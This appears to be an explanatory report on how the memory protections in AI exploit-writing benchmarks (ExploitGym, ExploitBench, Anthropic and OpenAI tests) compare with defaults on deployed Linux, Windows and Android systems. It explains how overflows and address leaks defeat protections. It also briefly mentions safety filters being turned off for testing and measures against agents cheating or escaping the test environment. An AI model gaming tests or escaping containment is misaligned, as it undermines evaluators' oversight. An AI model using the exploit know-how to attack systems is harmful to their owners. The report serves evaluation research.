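# How the protections on AI exploitation test targets compare with the defaults of deployed operating systems

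## Memory-corruption exploits and the protections against them

A memory-corruption exploit is an input that takes advantage of a program's mishandling of its own memory, in the worst case to make the program run instructions of the attacker's choice. The underlying bugs occur mostly in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Operating-system kernels, browsers and media libraries are largely written in these languages. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) cites counts from Microsoft and the Chrome team, both of which attribute about 70% of security defects to memory-safety failures. It also cites a rough estimate that rewriting all existing C and C++ code would cost $2.4 trillion, so the bugs will be around for a long time. Vendors have therefore added protections that make these bugs harder to exploit without removing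 them. The program may still crash when a bug occurs, but the attacker should not get control of it.

AI developers and academic groups now test whether models can write these exploits, and many of the tests switch off some of the protections. Each score applies to one configuration of program, operating system and processor. Judging what a score means for an office laptop or a phone requires knowing which real machines share that configuration.

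### From a bug to control of a program

In a hypothetical photo viewer, each image file contains a caption preceded by a number that gives its length in bytes. The programmer reserved a 64-byte buffer for the caption but forgot to check that the length was within that limit. If the number is 200, the viewer copies 200 bytes, and the last 136 overwrite whatever is in memory after the buffer.

This buffer is on the stack, the region where each running function keeps its local variables. The stack also holds the function's return address, which is where the processor continues in the code when the function finishes. The surplus bytes overwrite this address. If they are ordinary text, the processor jumps to a meaningless address and the viewer crashes, which is all the attacker has achieved so far.

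The attacker wants a particular wrong address, one that lets them decide what the processor does next. It could point to instructions hidden in the caption (code injection), or to instructions already in the viewer or its libraries that do harm when run out of order (code reuse).

Real bugs are seldom so easy to exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents must turn a crashing input into a working exploit, describes a longer process. The attacker starts with something like an overflow of a few bytes, gains stronger abilities such as reading or writing any address, and finally causes a concrete harm such as unauthorised code execution. Not every bug involves an overflow. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) distinguishes spatial errors, like the one in the viewer, from temporal errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up.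 Some attacks never redirect the processor. If the caption overflowed into a variable that records whether the user may delete files, the attacker could gain that permission without changing any code address.

### Where each protection interferes

A protection can first intervene at the stray write. Memory tagging, a feature of some Arm processors, labels pieces of memory and the pointers to them. The write causes a fault when it reaches memory whose label differs from the pointer's.

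Three protections run checks when a function returns. A stack canary is a secret value placed in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally overwrites the canary first, so the program checks the canary before returning and stops if it has changed. A shadow stack is a second copy of the return addresses, protected from the program's ordinary writes, which the processor compares with the first copy at each return. Pointer authentication, on Arm, places a signature in the unused bits of an address, so that an address without a valid signature fails the check.

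If the function returns to an address the attacker chose, non-executable memory (NX) still keeps code injected through the caption from running, because the caption is stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) hinders attacks that reuse existing code. It loads code and data at addresses that change from run to run, so the attacker no longer knows which address to write. The viewer's own code is randomised only if its developer built it as a position-independent executable (PIE).

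An attacker who can write elsewhere in memory may change the table where a program keeps the addresses of the library functions it calls, instead of the return address. Changing an entry redirects the next call to that function. Full relocation read-only (RELRO) makes the table unwritable once the program has started. Control-flow integrity (CFI) covers other stored addresses by checking, before an indirect jump or call, that the destination is permitted.

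A sandbox is the last protection, limiting what a process can do to the rest of the system once an attacker is already running code in it. Browser developers rely heavily on sandboxes, as Eric Lawrence of Microsoft notes in *Defensive Technology* (text/plain, 2025).

*SoK* (2024), a survey of run-time defences, uses a similar order. It divides an attack into five steps and places CFI at the step where the attacker diverts the program. In practice, the order matters less than a distinction in Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013). Some protections target one class of bug and try to detect its side effects before the attacker controls the processor, while others work against techniques that many exploits share. A canary, for example, does nothing about an overflow on the heap, the region for longer-lived data, whereas NX applies however the attacker gained control.

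### Non-executable memory

NX is the most widespread of these protections, and the others usually depend on it. An operating system manages memory in pages, which are small blocks of fixed size, and sets whether a program may read each page, write to it, or run it as code. The processor enforces the last of these permissions through a bit that AMD named NX and Intel named XD. Windows calls the feature Data Execution Prevention (DEP) and raises an access violation when a program tries to run code from a protected page. Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention* lists the stack and the default heap among the protected areas, so the photo viewer would crash at the first injected instruction.

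Before Windows XP Service Pack 2, code could run from memory that a program had requested only for reading and writing, according to Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009). Data Execution Prevention (DEP) now blocks this. According to Microsoft's *Exploit protection reference*, DEP is on for all 64-bit x86 and Arm programs on Windows and can't be turned off for them. It is also on by default for 32-bit x86 programs, but an administrator can disable it for a single process. This exception exists for legacy software, typically from before Service Pack 2, that generates code as it runs.

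Linux reached much the same position, but less uniformly. Ubuntu's *Process and memory protections* records that some PC makers shipped machines with NX disabled in the firmware, and that Ubuntu's kernel has ignored that setting since release 11.04. Ubuntu 9.10 introduced a partial emulation of NX for 32-bit kernels on processors without it. Protection also depends on a marker in the program file that indicates whether the stack must be executable. Modern compilers write this marker automatically. If it is missing, OpenSSF explains, the system has to assume that the program might need an executable stack. On 64-bit x86 kernels before Linux 5.8, a missing marker also made other readable pages executable.

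Some programs need to create code while they run. A browser, for example, compiles JavaScript into machine code for speed and must explicitly request executable memory to hold it. NX permits this. It also has to leave a program's existing code executable, so attackers began reusing that code, and defenders responded with ASLR.

### Four places where a protection can be absent

Whether a protection is present depends on the compiler and linker flags used to build the program and on the settings of the loader and kernel that start it, some of which are system-wide. It also depends on whether the processor has the necessary circuitry and whether the program has requested the protection, either through a call at start-up or an entry in the system's configuration.

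The table lists what several protections require, based on documentation from OpenSSF, Ubuntu, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project. A dash means the protection has no special requirement there.

| Protection | Build | Loader or kernel | Processor | Individual program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NX on Linux | Marker for a non-executable stack | Kernel support | NX or XD bit | – |
| Stack canary | Compiler flag | – | – | – |
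| ASLR for the main program on Linux | PIE flags | System-wide ASLR setting | – | – |
| Full RELRO | Linker flags | Loader fills the table at start-up, then locks it | – | – |
| Control Flow Guard (CFG), Microsoft's check on indirect calls | Compiler support | Windows kernel supplies the valid destinations | – | – |
| Shadow stack on Linux | Libraries compiled for it | Kernel 6.6 or later, configured for it | Shadow-stack support | Loader or program must switch it on |
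| Pointer authentication on Linux | Compiler flag | Kernel support, on by default in modern kernels | Armv8.3-A or later | – |

The shadow stack protects a program only if four conditions are met. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*, it needs suitable hardware, a kernel configured for the feature and libraries compiled for it, and the loader or the program itself must switch it on. A program file can carry a marker that declares it compatible, but the kernel does not act on the marker. Someone who inspects only the file could easily conclude that the protection is active when it is not.

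A protection left out at build time is the hardest to restore, because nobody can readily add the missing checks to a program that has already shipped. The omission is also easy to overlook. The GNU compiler, GCC, leaves many hardening options off in the version its own project publishes, and Linux distributions change those settings to differing degrees. Ubuntu's modified compiler hardens both Ubuntu's own packages and anything that users build with it. The same source code can therefore produce a program with a canary on one machine and without one on another, even though neither builder chose a security setting. Precompiled libraries keep whatever protections their builders gave them.

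A protection can also be missing without warning because the processor doesn't support it. Compilers can encode pointer authentication in instructions that older Arm chips ignore, so the same program file runs on both old and new chips, but without the protection on the old ones.

### Available, opt-in and default

A protection is available if somebody can switch it on, opt-in if each program must ask for it, and default if it is active on a system as shipped. DEP is a default for 64-bit Windows programs. Microsoft describes hardware shadow stacks on Windows as opt-in. On Linux, they were available but not default when support arrived. Phoronix's *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support* reports that the developers of glibc, the standard C library on most distributions, added the feature for version 2.39 but left it inactive. In its September 2025 guide, OpenSSF still tells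 users to enable it through an environment variable.

A protection that a vendor lists as on by default does not necessarily protect every program. Microsoft's *Evaluate exploit protection* lists CFG as on by default for the whole system, but CFG relies on instructions that the compiler inserts before each indirect call, and a program without them gains nothing from the system setting. Similarly, Ubuntu's feature matrix shows that in releases 22.04 to 26.04, Ubuntu's compiler on x86 by default generates the instructions required by CET, the processor technology behind shadow stacks. This does not establish that any program runs with a shadow stack.

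Windows left most of its protections off by default because any of them could break some existing application, perhaps at start-up and perhaps at random much later, Lawrence writes. Some protections were on from the start for 64-bit programs, since a program that had a 64-bit version in the mid-2000s was clearly still being maintained. Other developers had to opt in, release after release, and the makers of browsers and other internet-facing software generally did. For neglected programs, Microsoft offered a separate tool, and later a settings page in Windows, that let administrators force protections on at their own risk. According to Microsoft's *Customize exploit protection*, a setting for one program overrides the system-wide setting, so two programs on the same computer can have different protections even when the administrator has chosen a general policy.

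An operating system can support a protection for years while many of its programs do not use it. Microsoft (2014) was still drawing customers' attention to programs that did not use ASLR on systems that had long offered it. A platform-wide rule does not guarantee that every program has the protection either. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025), a study of virtual-reality headset software, checked individual program files for canaries, full RELRO, CFI and NX, although Android's compatibility rules already call for them.

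No single number can express how much a test target's protections differ from a real machine's. Even if each of the nine protections above could only be on or off, there would be 2^9 = 512 combinations, and some also vary in degree: RELRO can be partial or full, and ASLR can add few random bits or many. The protections' effects also depend on one another. A 2010 analysis, summarised in Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR*, found that the two together were very effective against the exploits of the day, though attackers could bypass both in some circumstances. A protection's effect also depends on the type of bug, and a canary, for example, is useless against overflows on the heap.

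Tests cover only part of this range. Wang and colleagues, for example, include no Windows, Android or iOS targets, and they caution that the browser-engine exploit they describe in detail comes from a controlled environment with several production protections turned off. A sound comparison has to consider each protection separately and give a version and date for each default. It also has to allow for the opposite case, since a test target with every protection on may be better protected than an old utility on a fully updated laptop.

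## What AI exploitation tests switch on and off

Most of the exploitation scores that AI developers now quote come from two academic benchmarks published in May 2026. *ExploitGym* (Wang et al., 2026) switches off a short list of protections for its main runs, while *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) leaves on whatever protections the software ships with. Other evidence comes from capture-the-flag suites, a set of university exercises and private tests on commercial software. The protection settings are harder to establish for most of these.

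Researchers switched off protections before language models could write exploits. Wang and colleagues note that earlier programs for generating exploits automatically often relied on disabled defences or on a heap layout fixed in advance.

Reports of these tests also mention disabled safeguards, meaning the filters and trained refusals that keep a public model from helping an attacker, rather than the protections on the target. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the filters off to measure the models' full ability.

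### Six switches on 898 real bugs

Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks involves a real vulnerability that the software's maintainers have since fixed. Of these, 520 concern ordinary (userspace) programs, 185 concern V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related software, and 193 concern the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled target, a description of the bug, an input that triggers it and the launch script, which shows how the target runs. Its exploit has to work against a separate copy of the target, where the agent can reach a secret string only by running unauthorised code.

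Each kind of target has two switches. For userspace programs, one controls stack canaries and the other controls ASLR together with PIE. For V8, the switches control ASLR and the V8 heap sandbox, which keeps corrupted JavaScript objects from reaching the rest of the process's memory. For the kernel, they control KASLR, the kernel's version of ASLR, and access to user namespaces, a Linux feature that exposes more of the kernel to unprivileged programs. Unlike the other features, user namespaces make the target less protected when they are available. Wang and colleagues ran every model on the full benchmark with all of these protections off.

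According to an appendix to their paper, the team tests userspace programs by changing the ASLR setting in the operating system and compiling each program with or without `-fstack-protector`, the basic compiler flag for canaries, and with or without the flags for PIE. The heap sandbox is also a build option. A boot parameter controls KASLR and a system setting controls namespace access, so the owner of a real machine could change either without recompiling.

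The userspace bugs affect 161 projects, including FFmpeg and OpenSSL, in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs by feeding malformed inputs to open-source software. OSS-Fuzz compiles its programs with sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program at its first memory error. Software rarely ships with sanitizers because they slow it down a lot. Wang and colleagues rebuilt every target without them, which made the targets more like deployed software. But Lee and Brumley describe the targets as fuzz harness targets, meaning that the agent attacks a small test program that feeds input to a library, whereas a real attacker would face a complete application.

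Some of ExploitGym's settings are stricter than those of an ordinary computer. The V8 targets run in d8, the engine's command-line shell, which normally gives scripts functions for reading files and running system commands. Wang and colleagues removed these functions, which web pages also lack. In the kernel tasks, the agent's code starts inside nsjail, a tool that restricts what a process may do, and must escape those restrictions as well as gain privileges. An ordinary program on a Linux desktop usually starts with fewer restrictions.

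The tests let the agent attack the target many times and reset it to a clean state after a crash. This weakens any protection that depends on chance, such as ASLR, because a wrong guess only delays the agent. The owner of a real server might notice a service that keeps crashing.

### Protections without a switch

ExploitGym has no switch for NX, RELRO, control-flow integrity, shadow stacks or pointer authentication. In both protected and unprotected runs, the compiler, operating system and processor determine these settings, so some of the protections may still be present. Wang and colleagues do not list which ones each program had.

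The experiments ran on Google Cloud machines and AMD servers with x86 processors, so Arm's pointer authentication and memory tagging were absent. Shadow stacks were very probably absent too, since nothing in the paper suggests that anyone switched them on. NX was probably present, as it is in most programs built with a modern compiler. In the one V8 exploit that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the model used functions already in the system's libraries, as an attacker would be likely to do if NX were on.

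The kernel targets raise the same difficulty. Roughly speaking, each comes with a kernel image from one of two Google projects: kernelCTF, which pays for working kernel exploits, and syzbot, which finds kernel bugs automatically. Both kinds of image are built with many options besides KASLR. The kernel runs in a virtual machine, whose configuration determines which processor features the kernel can use. An ExploitGym kernel with KASLR off therefore differs from an Ubuntu laptop's kernel in more than that one setting.

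One passage in the paper's detailed V8 example does not match its list of switches. Wang and colleagues say the production protections they disabled included Chrome's renderer sandbox, which confines the process behind a browser tab, and they describe what happened when they enabled it again. But the listed switches for V8 cover only ASLR and the heap sandbox, and the target is a standalone shell with no browser around it. The renderer sandbox is better counted as missing from ExploitGym's V8 tasks in both settings.

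According to their results section, Wang and colleagues switched standard defences on only for tasks that a model had already solved without them, although their introduction describes evaluating every task both ways. There is therefore no protected score for all 898 tasks. They also report one combined result for each kind of target, with no separate figures for canaries or ASLR. The procedure somewhat lowers the protected counts, because models do not solve the same tasks on every attempt, and a task that a model missed by chance in the unprotected run was not tried in the protected one.

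### Which setting the published scores use

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the baseline runs behind Anthropic's May 2026 scores had a two-hour limit and "security mitigations toggled off". Those scores therefore measure how well models exploit targets without the switchable protections. Anthropic ran the trials of its own Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

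It is harder to tell which target protections were on for OpenAI's later scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an updated version of the benchmark, "v1", with 869 tasks: 502 userspace programs (18 fewer than the original), 181 V8 bugs (4 fewer) and 186 kernel bugs (7 fewer). The new version keeps the agent's environment offline and prevents the agent from installing packages during a run. OpenAI presents these changes as measures against cheating and escape from the test environment. They restrict the agent but don't specify how the target is protected.

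The system card's account of ExploitGym does not specify which protections, if any, were on. Neither does the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists scores for Anthropic's models next to OpenAI's own. OpenAI most likely left the protections off, as in the original main runs, though this is an inference. Its description of a successful attempt otherwise matches the one for those runs, and it would have had good reason to mention turning the protections on, since they make the task harder.

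The two companies' runs also differ in other ways. OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit for its models and, according to the system card, capped the number of tokens instead. The original main runs stopped after two hours. An ExploitGym percentage from September and a count from May therefore cover different sets of tasks under different limits, even if the protections were the same.

### Release builds outside a browser

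ExploitBench covers one piece of software, V8, in more depth. It contains 41 known V8 bugs. For each one, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed the bug, a short description and a full set of debugging tools, but no input that triggers the bug. This is nearly the reverse of ExploitGym, which supplies the input and by default withholds the patch. ExploitBench gives the agent 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call.

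Lee and Brumley run these tests on V8's default release builds with "every deployed mitigation enabled", including the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries. They argue that disabling deployed protections changes the ability an evaluation measures. Their model for a realistic task is v8CTF, a Google programme that pays $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for a given bug against the deployed version of V8.

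ExploitBench's scoring also depends on the protections being on, because several of its 16 milestones would mean little with the heap sandbox and ASLR off. The milestones range from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Four are for abilities confined to the sandbox, and five are for abilities outside it, including three for discovering addresses that ASLR is meant to hide.

The milestones also help distinguish between models that fail. Most models would fail on a fully protected target, so a test that recorded only success or failure would give them the same score. ExploitBench gives partial credit for milestones, while ExploitGym gives none and gets a wider range of results by making the targets easier.

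The target is still d8, not a browser. OpenAI describes the set-up as "not a full Chrome renderer or production browser deployment". Cheng and colleagues explain that the highest milestone means running code anywhere in the V8 process, which in a browser would be like taking over an entire tab. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox, which ExploitBench does not test.

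"Default release build" also covers 41 somewhat different configurations, because each task uses the engine as it was when the bug existed, with the protections of that date. OpenAI adds that the ordinary protections are present where the V8 revision supports them. The dates are slightly uncertain. Lee and Brumley write that all the bugs were reported in 2024 or later, but both OpenAI and Cheng and colleagues discuss a task based on CVE-2023-6702, whose identifier dates from 2023. A bug's age matters because the heap sandbox is fairly recent. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues took only V8 bugs filed after 2024, which they give as the year the heap sandbox became a default.

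OpenAI suspected that its model had learned about the older bugs in training, so it built a newer version of the test for its own use. The new version contains 20 high-severity V8 bugs from 13 stable releases of Chrome, disclosed between June and August 2026. According to OpenAI, the agent must achieve code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. These releases include the protections that Google compiles into the browser for its users, so this target is closer to deployed software than either academic benchmark. OpenAI does not state whether Chrome's process sandbox was running. The sandbox can be disabled when the browser starts, and test environments often do this for convenience.

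### Firefox and Windows

Anthropic has tested its models on two kinds of target that the academic benchmarks leave out. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel, all with patches already public.

For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues again used a standalone shell in place of the browser, because it made the exploits simpler to verify. The agent received a vulnerable build and a patched build of this shell, both with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects many memory errors and stops the program. Ordinary Firefox users do not run such builds. AddressSanitizer helps a model recognise that it has triggered a bug, but it can stop an exploit that would succeed on the released version. The researchers do not state separately whether they judged the finished exploits on these builds, and they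 give no settings for ASLR or canaries.

The Windows target was a live virtual machine running the vulnerable build of Windows Server 2025. The researchers also modified this target for testing, so that triggering a memory bug crashed it immediately. They list no other settings. KASLR was evidently on, because they report that one model found a leak that defeated it, though the model did not complete an exploit. They recommend Control Flow Guard and hardware shadow stacks as protections that could remove whole classes of exploits, but do not say whether the test machine used them. The machine also ran a server edition, whose defaults may differ from those of Windows on an office laptop.

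### Competition puzzles and teaching exercises

Before 2026, AI developers relied heavily on capture-the-flag tasks, which come from competitions where players attack purpose-built programs or websites to obtain a secret string. Wang and colleagues list two suites that researchers have adapted for AI agents, NYU CTF Bench with 200 tasks and Cybench with 40. They say these tasks involve synthetic vulnerabilities in relatively small programs.

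Protections in such a suite vary by task, because each puzzle's author compiles the program and chooses its protections, often as part of the puzzle. A beginner's task may leave out the canary so that a simple overflow works, while a harder one may include every protection and give the player a way to discover an address. Only some of the tasks involve memory corruption, since the competitions also cover subjects such as cryptography and websites. The totals of 200 and 40 therefore don't show how many binary-exploitation targets have each protection, and Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't break this down. Inspecting the program files would partly answer this, because PIE, RELRO, the stack marker for NX and usually the canary leave traces in them, but ASLR also depends on the machine that runs the task.

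These suites now matter less for the strongest models. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag evaluation because its models had largely exhausted it. One replacement, Sandbox Bench, keeps the format but uses real software. Its 22 challenges involve language runtimes, file-format parsers and network proxies similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems. The company is withholding details of the software until maintainers have dealt with the bugs, and it does not describe the protections.

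The best-documented security teaching exercises come from SEED Labs. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, chose five of them: a buffer overflow, an attack that reuses library code, a format-string bug, a race condition and Dirty COW, a well-known flaw in the Linux kernel. They removed the explanatory comments and made a second version of each program with uninformative variable and function names. These changes left the bugs intact and were meant to prevent models from reciting solutions they had seen in training.

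Jin and colleagues do not state which protections were on, but their account of typical mistakes gives some hints. The expected solution to the buffer overflow places the attacker's code in the overflowing data and runs it there, which would fail if NX were active. The library-code exercise supplies the addresses the attacker needs, so ASLR was either off or irrelevant. References to a 32-bit processor register suggest 32-bit programs, which are now rare on desktop computers. The race condition and Dirty COW exercises depend on timing, and canaries and NX would not stop them. So at most three of the five exercises are relevant to these protections.

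The study's marking method also limits its use for this comparison. Jin and colleagues solved each exercise by hand, compared the models' code with their solutions and counted the errors that would have stopped the code from working. The target's configuration affected the results mainly through those solutions, which were presumably written for the machines that students use.

### What evaluators mean by "hardened"

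Developers' most serious claims concern "hardened" targets, whose configuration is the least clear. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as Critical, its highest level, if the model can develop exploits for previously unknown bugs in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A second route to Critical also refers to hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases "hardened" as "well-protected" but does not define it. In the system card for its earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cited their failure to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets as a reason they fell short of Critical.

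The word "hardened" has at least two meanings in these documents. OpenAI calls the V8 engine in ExploitBench hardened, meaning that it has the protections of a default release build. The system card's account of tests on an operating system describes a "hardened configuration", a phrase administrators generally use for settings stricter than the defaults, such as closing off features that most users don't need. If OpenAI used the phrase that way, the target was better protected than most real machines, but if it meant the default settings, the target was typical of them.

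OpenAI says the tests involved a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely deployed, and that the model had the source code and builds of each. It also says the attack on the operating system went from an unprivileged user to root, the administrator's account on Linux and other Unix-like systems. The company withholds the product names and detailed configurations to avoid endangering systems that may still be unpatched. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking the settings against a vendor's defaults.

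The browser test shows how easily the label "hardened" can mislead. OpenAI reports that the model first succeeded against a build that the company's experts later found lacked some production protections. They then had the model adapt its exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded again. *Path to Astra*, published two days before the system card, mentions only a hardened browser. If specialists with full access to a target can overlook a missing protection, a short public description is weak evidence that every protection was present.

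Irregular, a security company, tested the same model for OpenAI with its FrontierCyber suite, which contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware, including browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on "fully hardened" targets, whereas OpenAI's own testing did succeed against a hardened browser and kernel. The targets, the time allowed and the tools may all have differed, and "fully hardened" may describe a stricter configuration than "hardened". OpenAI does not say how many targets in the suite were fully hardened or what protections they had.

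### The settings side by side

In the ExploitGym rows, "off, then on" means the protection was off in the main runs and on in the protected re-runs. A dash marks a protection that does not apply to the target.

| Test and target | ASLR | Stack canary | V8 heap sandbox | Kernel controls | NX, RELRO, CFI and shadow stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, userspace | Off, then on, with PIE | Off, then on | – | – | Not stated |
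| ExploitGym, V8 shell | Off, then on | Not stated | Off, then on | – | Not stated |
| ExploitGym, Linux kernel | Not stated | Not stated | – | KASLR off, then on; user namespaces open, then restricted | Not stated |
| ExploitGym v1, OpenAI's runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ExploitBench, V8 shell | On | On | On | – | As in V8's default release build |
| OpenAI's newer V8 test, official Chrome for Linux | Not stated | As released | As released | – | As released |
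| Anthropic's Firefox test, engine shell | Not stated | Not stated | – | – | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Windows Server 2025 test | Not stated | Not stated | – | KASLR on (inferred) | Not stated |
| Cybench and NYU CTF Bench | Varies by task | Varies by task | – | Varies by task | Varies by task |
| Five SEED Labs exercises | Not stated | Not stated | – | Not stated | NX off in one exercise (inferred); others not stated |
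| OpenAI's "hardened" browser and kernel | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

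## Address randomisation: position-independent programs and 64-bit entropy

ExploitGym's main runs left ASLR off. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many memory positions the system would otherwise have chosen from. For a program's own code, that number is more than 100,000 times larger on some current desktop systems than on others.

### How a program gets its addresses

Each time someone opens the hypothetical photo viewer on Linux, the kernel picks three main new random addresses, one each for the viewer's own code, the shared libraries and the stack. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi et al., 2024), a measurement of ASLR on desktop systems, calls these base addresses because the kernel places everything else relative to one of them. The heap starts a further random distance past the end of the program, and large blocks of memory that the viewer requests later go next to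 the libraries.

An address in an ordinary 64-bit program has 47 usable bits. A page of memory can start only at a multiple of its own size, so with the usual 4 KB pages, the lowest 12 bits of any base address are always zero. That leaves at most 35 bits to randomise. Binosi and colleagues found no system that randomises all 35, partly because the stack and heap need room to grow.

In a program built without PIE, the linker writes absolute addresses into the machine code. The code works only if the loader puts it where the linker assumed, so it loads at the same address at every launch, on every computer that runs the same build. Krause (2024) notes in *Toolchain Necromancy* that such programs get no randomisation to begin with. Their libraries and stack still move, but an attacker can reuse the main program's code, which stays at fixed addresses. A PIE avoids the problem by expressing locations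 as distances from the current instruction.

Windows programs and libraries, by contrast, contain addresses that assume a preferred location, and the information needed to correct them if Windows loads the file elsewhere, according to *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* (Thompson, 2020). Processes can share one corrected copy only if they all use it at the same address. Windows therefore chooses an address when a file is first used and gives every later process the same one, even a process belonging to a different user. Only a reboot guarantees a new choice for every file.

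Two linker flags determine how much Windows can randomise a program's addresses. `/DYNAMICBASE` marks the program as compatible with ASLR, and `/HIGHENTROPYVA` lets Windows use addresses above 4 GB. Visual Studio has set both by default since its 2012 version. A third flag, `/FIXED`, removes the relocation information that Windows needs to move the program.

### What one leaked address reveals

On both Windows and Linux, ASLR moves a program or library as a single block, so two functions that are 256 bytes apart in the file are also 256 bytes apart in memory. If a bug in the photo viewer prints the address of one library function in an error message, an attacker with a copy of the same library can look up that function's offset from the start of the library, subtract it from the printed address to find where the library begins, and then work out the address of everything else in it. Thompson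 advises treating any log message or crash report that contains an address as a security bug.

A leaked address can also help an attacker locate neighbouring regions. Binosi and colleagues measured this as correlation entropy, the randomness left in the distance between two objects. On Linux, they found 13 bits between the main program and the heap, compared with almost 29 bits for either one alone. A leaked heap address therefore leaves about 8,000 possible positions for the program. Cook (*x86*, February 2024) explains that the 13 bits came from a 32 MB range that nobody had enlarged when x86 moved to 64 bits. Cook's kernel change enlarges it. Linux libraries are closer still, since the kernel usually places them next to each other or almost next to each other.

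On Windows, the leak can come from a program other than the one under attack. One service might reveal a system library's address in a debug message, and a second service with an overflow would have that library at the same address. A user with an ordinary account can also start another copy of a privileged program and read the address of its code from that copy.

### Who builds position-independent programs

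Fedora began building all its packages as PIE with release 23, in 2015. Ubuntu made PIE the default on 64-bit x86 in release 16.10, and Debian did so on most processors in version 9, in 2017. Android has required PIE for dynamically linked programs since version 5.0. On a current desktop distribution or phone, nearly all of the operating system's own programs therefore load at randomised addresses.

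Programs from other sources are less consistently position-independent. Ubuntu and Debian changed the compiler's default, so programs that users compile themselves are also PIEs. Fedora made the change mainly in its package-building settings, so a program compiled by hand there may still have a fixed address. Upstream GCC produces fixed-address programs unless whoever builds the compiler configures it otherwise. The Go toolchain's default build mode on Linux has also long produced fixed-address programs. Many server tools are written in Go, although its memory safety makes the classic overflow much less likely in them. On Windows, some companies still maintain legacy software with Visual C++ 6, which cannot mark a program as compatible with ASLR.

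An administrator can make Windows 8 or later move programs that lack the mark, but Thompson describes this as an optional setting.

### Random bits on each system

The Linux kernel setting `vm.mmap_rnd_bits` controls the number of random bits in the base address of libraries and other mapped memory. The kernel patch titled *x86* allows 28 to 32 bits for 64-bit programs and 8 to 16 for 32-bit ones. The kernel uses the minimum of each range unless a distribution chooses otherwise.

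Ubuntu and Arch Linux have both chosen the upper one. Cascardo (2023), in *UBUNTU*, proposed the change for Ubuntu's kernels in October 2023. According to a user's report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, it arrived between kernel versions 6.5.0-21 and 6.5.0-25, raising the setting from 28 to 32 and its 32-bit counterpart from 8 to 16. Arch's patch (Steffens 2024, *arch/Kconfig*) dates from January 2024. The extra randomness broke some software. ThreadSanitizer, a tool for finding concurrency bugs, stopped working on the new Ubuntu kernel because memory was in places the tool was not designed to handle (Launchpad, *ThreadSanitizer*).

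On 64-bit Arm, the lower limit is 18 bits with 4 KB pages, 16 with 16 KB pages and 14 with 64 KB pages. With 4 KB pages, an Arm server on the kernel's defaults therefore has about a thousand times fewer possible library positions than an x86 server on its defaults. The upper limit also depends on address length. Dulęba, in *arm64*, lists 33, 31 and 29 bits for the three page sizes with 48-bit addresses, and 24 bits for kernels with 39-bit addresses. Until a fix in April 2025, the list of upper limits had no entry for kernels built for 52-bit addresses, and Dulęba found their maximum stuck at 18 bits.

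When the phone starts, Android raises the setting to the highest value its kernel supports. A phone with 39-bit addresses would get a setting of 24 bits, and one with 48-bit addresses and 4 KB pages would get 33. The way Android starts apps makes this randomisation less effective, as explained below.

For Windows and macOS, which have no such public setting, measurements are more informative. Binosi and colleagues wrote a program that recorded the addresses of about 60 objects in its own memory. They ran it millions of times, rebooting the Windows machine 20,000 times and the Mac more than 5,000 times. These runs were still too few to see every possible address, so they estimated entropy from how often addresses repeated, with a stated error below 5%. That error probably explains why their Linux figures are slightly above the nominal 28 bits.

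| System | Main program | Libraries | Main stack | Heap, main thread | When the program and libraries move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.17, x86-64 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 28.8 | Every launch |
| Linux 6.4, x86-64 | 28.8 | 28.9 if small, 19.0 if 2 MB or larger | 30.8 | 28.9 | Every launch |
| Windows 11, x86-64 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 28.2 | 23 to 31 | Every boot |
| macOS 13.4.1, Apple M1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 3 to 13 | Program every launch, libraries every boot |

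The Linux heap figures are for small blocks. All the test programs were PIEs or, on Windows, used both ASLR flags. The Windows results agree with Thompson's 2020 figures of 17 to 19 bits for 64-bit programs and libraries and 8 bits for 32-bit ones. Windows randomises code much less thoroughly than the stack and heap, which helps an attacker who wants to reuse code.

A 64-bit Windows program whose developer turned off high-entropy ASLR has to fit below 4 GB. Windows places memory at multiples of 64 KB, so there are at most 4 GB / 64 KB = 2^16 starting positions, or 16 bits of entropy, and in practice fewer. With high-entropy ASLR on, the stack and heap have far more than 16 bits, so they benefit most from it.

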